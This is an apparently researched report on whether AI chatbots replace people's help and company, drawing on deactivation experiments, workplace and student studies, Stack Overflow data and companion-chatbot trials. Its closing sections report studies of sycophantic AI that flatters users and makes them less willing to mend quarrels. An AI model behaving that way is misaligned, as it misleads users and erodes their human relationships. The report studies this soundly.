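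Some people would gladly repay help but can't. Offer (2012), in *The burden of reciprocity*, used published ethnographies of low-income American families to explain how this breaks up networks. Other members may exclude a person who has nothing to give back, or she may withdraw because she can't bear to take without returning. Offer's model doesn't measure how common either is. Having a good network is demanding too. Florida State University's *Give in order to receive* reports that low-income mothers in Chicago, Boston and San Antonio who had strong support also carried a substantial burden of helping others.

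In the earlier model of two neighbours, a small increase in one neighbour's need can end the other's help. Each favour is worth 10 to the recipient and costs the helper 6, and at first each neighbour needs one half the time. If one of them has a chronic illness and needs the favour 60 percent of the time, the healthier neighbour can expect to gain only 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 6 = 0.4 a period. Her expected future gains are worth 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, less than the 6 it costs her to help today, so she will stop if she is purely self-interested. A service worth only 3 would then clearly benefit the ill neighbour, because she has no informal help left to lose.

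### Shame and control

People who depend on help may also have to accept the helper's opinions. Ruby Banks, Magnolia's daughter, told Stack that her relatives had broken up her relationships with several men. She thought her mother feared losing the money Ruby gave and the errands she ran. Ruby said she would leave town if she ever married, and when she did marry, she left the state that evening. Her relatives may have been right about some of the men, but they could press their view because they and Ruby relied on each other.

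Formal services can free people from this kind of control. A woman with her own benefits or a nursery place for her child has less to fear from an aunt's disapproval, and a person can ask a chatbot about a debt without starting gossip. But services, especially means-tested ones, can also humiliate people. The welfare office in The Flats also influenced people's private lives, since a mother could lose her benefits by marrying.

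### What givers and communities could lose

Defenders of mutual aid can distinguish chosen help from compelled help, and can value a neighbour who likes being asked without approving of what happened to Ruby. But the distinction is hard to apply when people help out of both enjoyment and obligation, as many do. Ruby believed that people should help one another and didn't want to turn her mother down, yet she also said she could have had most of what she needed if she hadn't had to share.

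Helping may also make the helper happier. Many early experiments on this were small, and small samples can hide real effects or produce false ones (World Happiness Report, 2019). In 2020, the psychologist Lara Aknin and colleagues repeated the main designs with many more people. Among 712 students, those who bought a treat for a sick child felt happier afterwards than those who bought one for themselves. But among 1,950 adults, those who recalled spending money on someone else were no happier than those who recalled spending it on themselves. A third experiment, with 5,199 people, found only a small difference.

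*The Emotional Rewards of Prosocial Spending Are Robust and Replicable* reviews all 15 published preregistered experiments on spending. It describes the results as somewhat mixed but argues that the emotional benefit of spending on others holds up in large samples.

Acts of kindness may improve well-being more than spending does. In a 2025 trial by Maria Naclerio and colleagues, participants who did three kind acts a week for two weeks saw their depression, anxiety and loneliness fall relative to a control group, according to debrasustin's *Prosocial Behavior Improves Well-being*. People who were kind to themselves instead improved only on depression. Proulx, Castaneto and colleagues (2025) still call for more large preregistered experiments on different kinds of helping in *A narrative review of the consistency, rigor and generalizability of experiments*.

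These experiments tested small, brief acts of generosity, so they are weak evidence about someone who nurses a parent for years. The Japanese carers who took on more work after a benefit cut felt worse. The results suggest that a neighbour who answers the occasional question would lose a modest pleasure if people stopped asking. She could get it back by helping someone else, but the bell ringers' experiment showed that people give much less when nobody asks.

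A community may also value abilities that no member would pay to maintain. Suppose that thirty households share a street, and one woman answers so many of their questions that she knows who is ill and who has a spare key. Her knowledge could be very useful in an emergency. Suppose it is worth $2 a year to each household, or $60 in total, and she would need $40 a year to make up for her interrupted evenings. If her neighbors stop calling, her knowledge will go out of date, and no household will pay $40 to restore it when its own benefit is only $2.

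This argument is sound, but people can use it to justify almost any burden, because nobody has measured the benefit and the burden falls on one woman. The households could share it by organising a rota or an annual fire drill. If they wouldn't do even that, they may not value her knowledge as highly as the example assumes.

### When is a loss of help a harm?

A decline in informal help is harmful if it ends relationships that people would have chosen to keep, or if it leaves people who don't use the AI service worse off. Otherwise, it is not a problem that people do fewer favours for each other.

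People can choose to stop helping each other and still be harmed, as the two neighbours in the model were when they lost something they would have chosen to keep. This kind of harm occurs only when both people want the tie. Ruby's relatives wanted to keep her close, but she wanted to go, so her departure doesn't count.

The second condition covers the people in Karnataka who were unlikely to borrow and lost ties, and the uninsured Ghanaians who may have received fewer gifts. The Ghanaian givers were probably relieved, so the same change could have helped one person and harmed another. The test only identifies the harm, and someone still has to weigh it against the gains. A cousin losing a share of a worker's wages may deserve less weight than a sick man losing visits.

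To apply the test, researchers could ask people, before a service arrives, whom they would want to keep seeing even if they never needed help again. They could check a few years later which of those ties had survived, and compare people who don't use the service with similar people in places it hasn't reached.

Suppose the parent with the feverish baby asks a chatbot instead of the woman next door. Whether this does harm depends largely on the neighbor. If she is glad of the rest and the two stay friendly, it does none. If she lives alone, doesn't use a chatbot and liked being asked, she has lost something, and the parent may never find out.

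## Are people asking AI instead of each other?

In a recent experiment, people who gave up AI for two weeks saw somewhat more of others and felt slightly less lonely. Most of them had used AI for tasks rather than company, which suggests that relying on it for practical help can reduce contact between people. The experiment is weaker evidence that AI replaces the help people give each other, because few participants said they had started asking people for the help they used to get from AI. But some workers and students report asking each other less, and programmers have almost stopped posting questions on a website where strangers once answered thousands a day.

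### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to temporarily stop using AI assistants between May and July 2026. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day. All had used ChatGPT for at least a month, and for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

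About 84 percent of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. A fifth had never used it for social purposes, and only about 3 percent of the conversations collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. The results are therefore unlikely to come mainly from people looking for a substitute for a chatbot's company.

The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much participants differed from one another at the start.

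| Outcome | Difference between groups | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 | 0.016 |

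An effect of 0.10 is small. It would move someone from the middle of the group to being less lonely than about 54 percent of it. Participants' mood and general wellbeing did not detectably change.

The average difference in time spent socialising could be due to chance, but the gap between the groups clearly widened day by day (p < 0.001). People may need a week or so to get back into the habit of seeing others, in which case a longer experiment would find a larger effect.

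Working time hardly changed when participants lost access to AI, and the margin of error makes an increase of more than about 0.11 standard deviations unlikely. This does not support the hope that AI saves people time that they can spend on each other, because people who lose AI should then work longer and have less time for their friends. However, participants may have got less done in the same hours, or put off some tasks until they could use AI again.

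### Where did the extra contact come from?

At the end, the 14-day group described in writing how their social lives had changed. About 42 percent mentioned an improvement, about as many reported little or no change, and 9 percent described worse or mixed results. Only 7.7 percent, or about 20 people, mentioned turning to others for help or contact they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues.

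Other explanations were at least as common. In 19 percent of responses, people described seeking more interaction in general, for example by staying longer in conversations. About 9 percent mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and a similar share felt more present when they talked to others. A break from almost any absorbing website might have these effects. In earlier experiments, people who gave up social media also spent more time with others offline.

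The 7.7 percent figure is probably too low, because the question was about social life rather than help. But if AI replacing people's help were the main cause of the reduced contact, more participants should have noticed it. The experiment is stronger evidence that AI use reduces contact than that it crowds out help.

Zhao and colleagues also found that participants who were more sociable after one week, or more satisfied with their social contact, were less lonely after two. Greater sociability and satisfaction could therefore account for part of the effect, but chance differences in people's lives could produce the same pattern. For example, someone whose old friend is in town will both go out more and feel less lonely.

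People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer gained more from stopping, but how many minutes a day they used it made no difference. This counts slightly against the idea that AI simply uses up time, since the heaviest users should then have gained most. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more of what they do.

### Dropout, payment and expectations

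About 14 percent of the 14-day group left before the final survey, compared with 26 percent of the one-day group. More of the 14-day group probably stayed because they could earn an $80 bonus, while the one-day group could earn only $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group were becoming less lonely than those who stayed, their departure would exaggerate the effect.

For dropout to explain the whole effect, the extra participants who left would need to have improved by about 0.74 standard deviations more than those who stayed, which seems unlikely. But a gap of 0.25 would account for a third of the effect, and the rest would probably not be statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data to adjust for dropout, though reweighting corrects only for differences they measured.

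Participants also knew how long they had given up AI, and they reported their own loneliness and social contact. Someone who has just gone two weeks without AI for a study may expect to feel more sociable and answer accordingly. The researchers had the comparison group stop for a day partly to reduce this problem, but people who stopped for one day may still have expected less change than those who stopped for fourteen.

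The sample also left out anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably included too few people who depend heavily on AI for their jobs and too many who already wanted a break from it. About a fifth of those who finished the 14 days had used AI at some point, so the effect of stopping completely may be larger than the table shows.

The lower loneliness two weeks later is hard to interpret. Participants could use AI again by then, but those in the 14-day group reported using it much less than the others. Usage records from the people willing to share them showed no significant difference. If the self-reports are right, people may have stayed less lonely because they were still using less AI, not because two weeks without it had a lasting effect.

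The experiment also can't show what a society without AI would be like, because participants gave it up while their friends and colleagues kept it. A participant could ask a colleague for ideas, but the colleague had no more reason than before to ask the participant. If everyone had stopped using AI, people would have both asked and received more questions, and the effect on their social lives might have been larger. In a society that had never had AI, the effect might have been smaller, because people would have found other ways to manage alone, such as books and search engines.

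### Would workers still ask a colleague?

In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether using AI for a task makes workers less inclined to involve a colleague afterwards. They asked 248 Americans in office-type jobs to imagine preparing part of a presentation due that day, while a colleague worked on another part. Most read ten short scenarios, two in which they did the task without AI and eight in which they used it. After each, they rated on a five-point scale whether they would value, seek and use the colleague's feedback.

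Workers' willingness to seek help was 0.24 points lower on average when AI had helped, and they felt less connected to the colleague by about the same amount. Willingness fell most for brainstorming (0.41 points), followed by improving a draft (0.26). The drop was smaller, and could be due to chance, when workers wanted reassurance about their own judgement (0.17) or needed to look up facts (0.12).

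Looking up facts was affected least, even though AI does it well. Workers were already less inclined to involve a colleague in this task than in any other, so AI had less asking to replace. Several said they didn't want to bother people with questions they could answer themselves. For brainstorming, one participant expected better ideas from AI than from coworkers. Another reason, Chow and colleagues suggest, is that it is hard to tell when a list of ideas is good enough, so a polished list may make people stop looking too soon.

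The results may not carry over to real offices. People who say they would ask a colleague often don't, and the scenarios left out most of what affects the decision, such as whether the colleague looks busy. Everyone in the study already used AI at work at least a few times a week, and the researchers excluded people who distrusted it. Each participant also saw scenarios with and without AI, which made the study's purpose fairly easy to guess.

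Zixuan Yu and two colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed service workers in China. Chow and colleagues report that, in this survey, employees who worked more with AI sought less help from others, apparently because they felt better able to cope. The survey covered actual jobs rather than imaginary ones, but people who cope well may also be quicker to take up AI, which could explain the link.

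### Private and shared AI

In half of the AI scenarios, the worker used AI privately, and in the other half, they used it in a workspace that colleagues could read. Workers were 0.31 points less willing to seek a colleague's help after using AI privately. It made no detectable difference whether the AI assisted with the task or did it for them, or whether it had access to the company's documents.

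By these figures, private AI lowered willingness to seek help by roughly 0.39 points compared with no AI, while shared AI lowered it by only about 0.09. If the same is true of real behaviour, much of the loss comes from making AI private rather than shared, which employers and software companies can change.

Participants gave several reasons. With a shared workspace, they could ask for help "without me having to explain it from scratch", and colleagues could see that they had already tried. They also didn't have to reveal that they had used AI. A shared workspace may also preserve some of the side benefits of asking, because a colleague who sees the question learns what the worker is struggling with, much as the neighbour did from the call about the fever.

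But the scenarios made sharing look easy, because colleagues could already see the problem and the worker never had to decide whether to admit to it. In a real office, some people might avoid the shared workspace because they don't want to admit to a problem, and ask nobody. Chow and colleagues also warn that the workspace could shift work onto the helper, who may have to read a long exchange with an AI before finding out what the question is.

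### Asking without owing

Jiajing Zhai and Jiayu Gina Qu, whose research Chow and colleagues cite, found that workers felt less indebted after getting help from AI than from a colleague. They also felt more in control of their own work, which made them more likely to ask AI again.

Computing students in *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences* (2024) said they were reluctant to burden classmates with frequent questions, and that AI let them get past common problems without using up goodwill. But they also valued the camaraderie of struggling with a problem together, which they could not get from ChatGPT.

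Owing nothing is a relief for someone who hates asking for help. But owing each other small favours gives people a reason to stay in touch, and a neighbour may feel less able to ask for a favour if nobody owes them one.

In a 2023 study summarised by Chow and colleagues, Pok Tang and colleagues found that employees who used AI more often at work were lonelier, slept worse and drank more alcohol. But these employees also felt a stronger need for company, which led them to help their colleagues more. The AI systems they used were much less capable than today's, and workers in isolated jobs may simply have used AI more.

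If the pattern is real, it is another reason not to judge people's ties by how many favours they do. An employer who counted acts of help would conclude that AI had improved relations in the office, even though the people helping felt more alone. The pattern also suggests that crowding out may partly correct itself, since people who miss company can look for it by offering help. That would work less well if their colleagues had also stopped needing help.

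### Students who ask ChatGPT first

For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen said AI was now often involved when they asked classmates for help, and 11 had noticed effects on their student community, such as people feeling more isolated.

Some students had stopped asking each other for help. One missed the comfort of knowing that a friend was stuck on the same assignment, but said that "if GPT has been able to solve it, then we're not gonna ask". Others still asked, but a student who said she was struggling would probably be told to use ChatGPT. Another student lost the help she used to get from friends even though she had never used AI herself. When she asked them for a hint, they sent her code that ChatGPT had written.

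Giving help had changed too. One student described putting a classmate's question into ChatGPT and passing on the answer. The classmate was grateful, but the student felt she had done nothing. This would still count as a favour in most surveys, though the helper had not needed to know anything about the problem or the person who asked.

Class discussion groups had also become quieter. One student remembered people posting many homework questions on Discord, a group messaging service, but said hardly anyone talked in the groups for her newer classes. Another had stopped browsing other people's questions after she began using ChatGPT more. Older students worried that newcomers no longer met people who could tell them about jobs or which courses to take, things a student may not know to ask about.

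Some students felt they had lost little or nothing themselves. One was glad not to spend a whole evening stuck on a problem and used the time for more of the programming he enjoyed. Another thought his classmates had become less sociable but said he was affected "only a little bit" and still compared solutions with friends.

Hou and colleagues describe their evidence as anecdotal and intend it to generate ideas rather than measure how common these changes are. Their interviewers asked directly how AI had affected students' interactions, which may have encouraged students to blame AI for changes that had other causes. The older students were also comparing recent classes with earlier ones, and advanced classes might be quieter anyway because students have already found the two or three friends they work with.

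### Anthropic's engineers

Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI system Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Many of them now went to Claude first with questions they would once have asked a colleague. One said they took 80 to 90 percent of their questions to Claude, and another said Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80 percent.

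These percentages don't show how much less people asked each other. The first employee also reported asking far more questions than before. Suppose someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks 20 in total, 85 percent of them to Claude. Colleagues would then get three, a fall of 70 percent. If the total had instead risen to 70, colleagues would still get about ten. Anthropic did not count the questions employees asked one another, so either could be true.

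About half of those interviewed said collaboration in their teams had not changed. Some said they took routine questions to Claude and asked colleagues the ones that depended on knowing the company or the project. Others worked with colleagues less and disagreed about whether this was a loss. One no longer felt bad about taking up other people's time, while another was sad to need colleagues less.

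A senior engineer said it was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but that they now got better answers and learned faster. In this example, the loss falls on the person who used to give the help, so a survey of junior staff alone would miss it.

Anthropic's employees are an unusual group because they build AI, had early access to it and may want it to succeed. They also answered under their own names, and those with strong opinions were probably more likely to volunteer. AI has become much more capable since then. The findings are most useful as an early view of what may happen in other offices.

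### The collapse of Stack Overflow

The best records of people asking each other for practical help come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post questions and others answer them unpaid. The site depends on generalised reciprocity, in which people help others without expecting those same people to help them back. The table shows the number of new questions each month, which Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* using the site's public data.

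| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (launch of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The figures leave out deleted questions, and a month's count can change depending on when someone looks it up. Neither problem comes close to explaining a fall of more than 99 percent since ChatGPT's launch.

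However, the number of questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by almost half between 2014 and ChatGPT's launch. Many programmers blame the site's culture, in which moderators quickly closed questions as duplicates and beginners often got rude replies. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* adds that from about 2020, programmers were joining groups on Discord and Telegram, where they still asked other people for help but in a more relaxed setting.

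But the earlier decline was much slower, averaging about 7 percent a year. At that rate, programmers would still have posted about 82,000 questions in September 2026. The rise of AI is the most obvious explanation for the difference. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools grew from 44 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025. In ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it*, one freelance programmer said he used to visit the site ten times a day and had not been there for at least a month.

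In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow says developers report asking more advanced questions and using the site to check answers from AI. A shift to harder questions would be specialisation, but the site now gets less than 1 percent as many questions as it did in November 2022. Even if every question is now advanced, programmers are asking fewer advanced questions there than they did then, unless those made up less than 1 percent of the total.

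Simple questions may also have kept the site going. "The routine questions are what generates traffic," the researcher Sharma says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*. Someone who came to ask something easy might stay to answer something hard. Similarly, the two neighbours in the example stopped doing large favours for each other once a service took over the small ones. *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* (Amir, 2026) reports that expert contributors are leaving as well.

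The people who lose most when programmers ask AI instead of each other may be those who would have read the answers later. A programmer who asks a chatbot about an error message gets an answer in seconds, without the risk of having the question closed as a duplicate. But an answer on Stack Overflow was public, so thousands of people with the same problem could find it later, along with comments from users who had found that it no longer worked. A chatbot's answer usually stays in one person's chat history. Cornelißen points out that the same thing happens within teams, where five people may ask AI the same question separately and get five slightly different answers.

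Most people who exchanged answers on Stack Overflow never met, so the loss of personal ties is probably small. This makes the site strong evidence that AI can replace help between strangers, but we can learn little from it about help between friends or colleagues. Answering a stranger's question about code is also one of the easiest kinds of help for AI to take over, because both the question and the answer are text.

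Programmers still ask people they know. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 70 percent of respondents said they ask AI when looking for answers, and 64 percent said they visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions. But when they need a specific answer, 72 percent turn to the people they work with, a larger share than consult the code or its documentation. The published summary gives no earlier figure, so colleagues may be getting fewer questions than they used to. Most of those questions may also come in writing, since only 18 percent of respondents go to an office every day.

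## Does AI company replace human company?

A programmer who asks a chatbot about an error message instead of asking strangers on a website gives up very little company. But someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day might otherwise have told a friend, and such conversations help keep friends close. Chatbots can relieve loneliness for a short time, but trials lasting two to four weeks have found little benefit beyond that. Whether AI replaces human company is less clear, because most of the evidence comes from people who chose how much to use it.

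### How many people use AI for company?

Between May and August 2026, Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. In the median country, 93 percent had a close friend they knew in person, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026).

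If both figures applied to a single country, at most 7 of the 33 percent of young people who use AI for company could lack a close in-person friend. At least 26 of the 33, or nearly four in five, would have one. So AI is seldom the only company these young people have, although they may still see their friends less because of it.

Adults report similar rates, but few use AI this way often. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that 33 percent of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily, and most used general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have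 social interactions with AI.

These conversations are a small part of what people type, about 3 percent among the ChatGPT users in the two-week deactivation experiment. But a person who mostly asks about spreadsheets may care most about the one conversation she has about her marriage.

Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, but Gallup could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. A third factor could also explain the link, since money, safety at home and relationships with parents or carers mattered more to young people's wellbeing than their online habits did. In 14 of the 16 countries, Gallup used online panels that were not designed to represent the population, and people who answer online surveys may be more inclined to talk to chatbots.

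The survey also gives a reason to doubt people's own sense of what helps with loneliness. Those who scrolled through videos or posts when lonely found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. Yet young people who often scrolled through short videos were lonelier and had lower wellbeing, so scrolling may feel helpful without reducing loneliness for long.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

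The best-known evidence that chatbots help comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In April 2023, the researchers recruited 601 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned each person to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some talked to a chatbot, and others talked to a chatbot that posed as a human. The table shows average loneliness before and after the 15 minutes, with higher scores meaning more loneliness.

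| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a person did, and people had expected it to help less. Both effects were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, which is far less capable than today's systems, so a current one might do better.

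The comparison with a person is weaker than it looks. The person was another paid stranger, so the experiment can't show how a chatbot compares with a friend. The groups were so small that the study could have missed a sizeable difference. Assignment was not fully random, because anyone who waited more than a minute for a human partner was matched with the disguised chatbot instead. De Freitas and colleagues also excluded about half of the recruits, mostly for failing a confusingly worded check question, but the results were similar when they included those people.

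The benefit may last longer than 15 minutes. In another of their experiments, an AI companion consistently reduced loneliness over a week. A further experiment suggested that chatbots helped mostly by making people feel heard, and less by conversing skilfully.

Older people who live alone might have the most to gain, since many of them have little human company to replace. Fortune (2026) mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Such a decline is hard to interpret without a comparison to similar people who had no chatbot, because people may join when they are loneliest and feel better later anyway. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, told Fortune that a chatbot can't replace in-person contact even if it brings temporary relief.

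### A chatbot, a stranger or a journal

In a longer trial, people had a clear advantage over a chatbot. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes how the university's researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another, randomly chosen first-semester student. Others texted a chatbot designed to listen, validate their feelings and express care. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

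According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9 percent among students who texted a fellow student, and by about 2 percent both among those who texted a chatbot and among those who wrote a daily sentence in a journal. The researchers had thought the chatbot might help as much as a fellow student. Students did use the chatbot, and PsyPost reports that both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day.

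The two experiments are compatible if a chatbot improves how people feel during and just after a conversation but adds little from one week to the next. A fellow student can also offer more than conversation, since she may know which lecture hall is freezing and the two could meet for lunch. First-semester students have unusually few friends and are more likely than most people to make new ones, so texting a stranger might do less for a 50-year-old.

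The trial provides causal evidence that a supportive chatbot is a poor substitute for a person, but no evidence that people replace human company with chatbots. The researchers decided who texted whom, so no student gave up a friend's company to talk to the chatbot.

The stranger was probably lonely too. When two students text each other, the same eight messages can make both feel less alone, whereas a student who texts a chatbot is the only one who benefits. If the chatbot does replace a person, measuring only how much better its users feel will therefore miss part of the loss, because it leaves out the student who would have received the messages.

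### A month of warmer or colder AI

Makers of AI can choose how friendly to make it, and two large trials have tested whether that choice affects people's social lives. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. Some typed, while others spoke to a neutral or an engaging voice, and the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. None of these assignments significantly affected loneliness or how much people socialised with others.

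Kirk and colleagues varied the AI's warmth more precisely. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama, an open AI model, that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. They made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting this direction. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user's life, while the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned the 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

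People became more attached to the warmer versions. On 100-point scales, users of the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than users of the colder versions did, and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI company in future. But the warmer versions' lead in how engaging they were shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth.

About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers compare to the early stages of dependence. Warmth made the pattern somewhat more common, adding about one case for every 23 people who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one.

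Despite the attachment, warmth had no clear effect on people's social health, a combined score for loneliness and social connection. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations in favour of the warmer versions (95 percent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), so a meaningful harmful effect over four weeks is unlikely.

These results are only partly reassuring. Participants spent about two to three and a half hours with the AI over the whole month, too little to keep them from seeing friends. Everyone in both trials used a chatbot, so neither trial could detect an effect that warm and cold chatbots share. The desire for more AI company might also matter later, when people are no longer limited to ten minutes a day.

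Participants assigned to discuss personal and emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those assigned to discuss British politics. This difference seems to reflect a benefit from discussing politics rather than harm from discussing feelings. Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, those who discussed politics for a month were better off, while those who discussed their feelings for a month were no worse off. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one conversation or a month of them, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between topics.

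### Following users for a year

Heavy AI users are more likely to lose human company than people who talk to an AI for ten minutes for a study. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters and other invented companions. Of these, 439 answered a second survey an average of one year later.

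At the time of the second survey, people who used the service more intensively spent less time with others in person, on average 0.17 standard deviations less for each standard deviation of intensity. People who spent less time with others also had lower wellbeing. The pattern was much the same for using chatbots as companions and for confiding in them.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that heavier users had lower wellbeing mainly because they had less contact with other people, but judging by their own figures, reduced contact explains only about a quarter of the link. For intensity of use, time with others accounts for −0.02 of the association with wellbeing. The remaining −0.06 is larger, though not statistically significant. Some of it could reflect troubles, such as illness or losing a job, that both lower people's wellbeing and lead them to chatbots.

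Even for the part of the association that involves contact with other people, the direction of cause is uncertain. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not check whether it had fallen. A user whose closest friend moved away during the year would have fewer people to see and more free evenings for Character.AI, and the data would look the same as if Character.AI had replaced human company. The 63 percent dropout rate is a further problem, because intensive users were less likely to return and unhappy users were more likely to. Statistical adjustments can only partly correct for this.

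People can drift into using AI for company, a finding that bears more directly on the worry about everyday help. Users who talked to chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after accounting for how many had wanted a companion to begin with. Of the 331 who kept using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in a way that suggested companionship rose from 173 to 217. But all of them had chosen a service built around characters, and someone who asks ChatGPT about tax forms may never take that step.

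In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, which made it easier to study which change comes first. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they tended to be lonelier later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected later.

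The broader measure deserves more weight, because the answer to a single question can reflect a bad week. But it changes more slowly, so a year may be too short for chatbots to affect it. A temporary setback could distort the results for either measure. Someone whose relationship ends in March may turn to a chatbot at once and still be lonely in June, whether or not the chatbot made things worse. In a passage quoted by PsyPost, Folk and Dunn advise against strong conclusions because their analyses were exploratory.

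The case that loneliness leads people to AI is somewhat stronger than the case that AI company makes them lonely. The best causal evidence that AI reduces human contact is still the two-week deactivation experiment, but few of its participants had used AI mainly for company.

### Flattery and the demands of friendship

AI could also weaken friendships by changing what people expect of each other, even if they spend as much time with their friends as before. A chatbot is never tired or preoccupied with its own problems, and many chatbots tend to agree with whatever the user thinks, which researchers call sycophancy. People who get used to this could start to find it tiring to talk to a friend who is sleepy or who disagrees with them.

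*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. The longest was a three-week experiment with a sample that matched the American census. A sycophantic AI immediately gave people the kind of emotional support they associate with close friends and family. After three weeks, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from them. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions.

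Because this was an experiment, it is better evidence of harm than the year-long surveys. But it measured people's satisfaction and whom they would ask, and people can be less satisfied with their friends and still see them just as often. The dissatisfaction might also fade. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood by the AI each week, and the decline was steeper for the warmer versions.

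Market pressure may still favour flattery. Most people in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Feeling heard was also the main reason chatbots relieved loneliness in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. A company that wants to comfort its users could therefore build much the same product as one that wants to keep them talking. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased steadily in AI models released between 2023 and 2025.

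AI company may affect some people more than others. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that people who were keener to connect with others tended to see a companion chatbot as more human, and that people who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. This is a correlation between people's answers, so it doesn't prove that seeing the chatbot as human caused the effects. But an AI's warmth does seem to encourage that view. In the British trial, it moved people's ratings of the AI 14 points towards "friend" on a 100-point scale from tool to friend.

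AI flattery could do the most damage when a user has quarreled with someone. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's long-term effects, describes early research suggesting that sycophantic AI makes people feel less responsible for a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. A friend who hears the same story may also take the user's side, but she may know the other person or remember that the user has done the same thing before.

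An invented example shows how this would affect people who don't use AI. Suppose two friends fall out, and the friendship survives if at least one of them calls to make up. If each has a 50 percent chance of calling, it survives 75 percent of the time. If one of them consults a flattering chatbot and her chance of calling drops to 30 percent, it survives 65 percent of the time. The other friend is then more likely to lose the friendship, though she has done nothing differently. If both consult a chatbot, with the same effect, the friendship survives 51 percent of the time.

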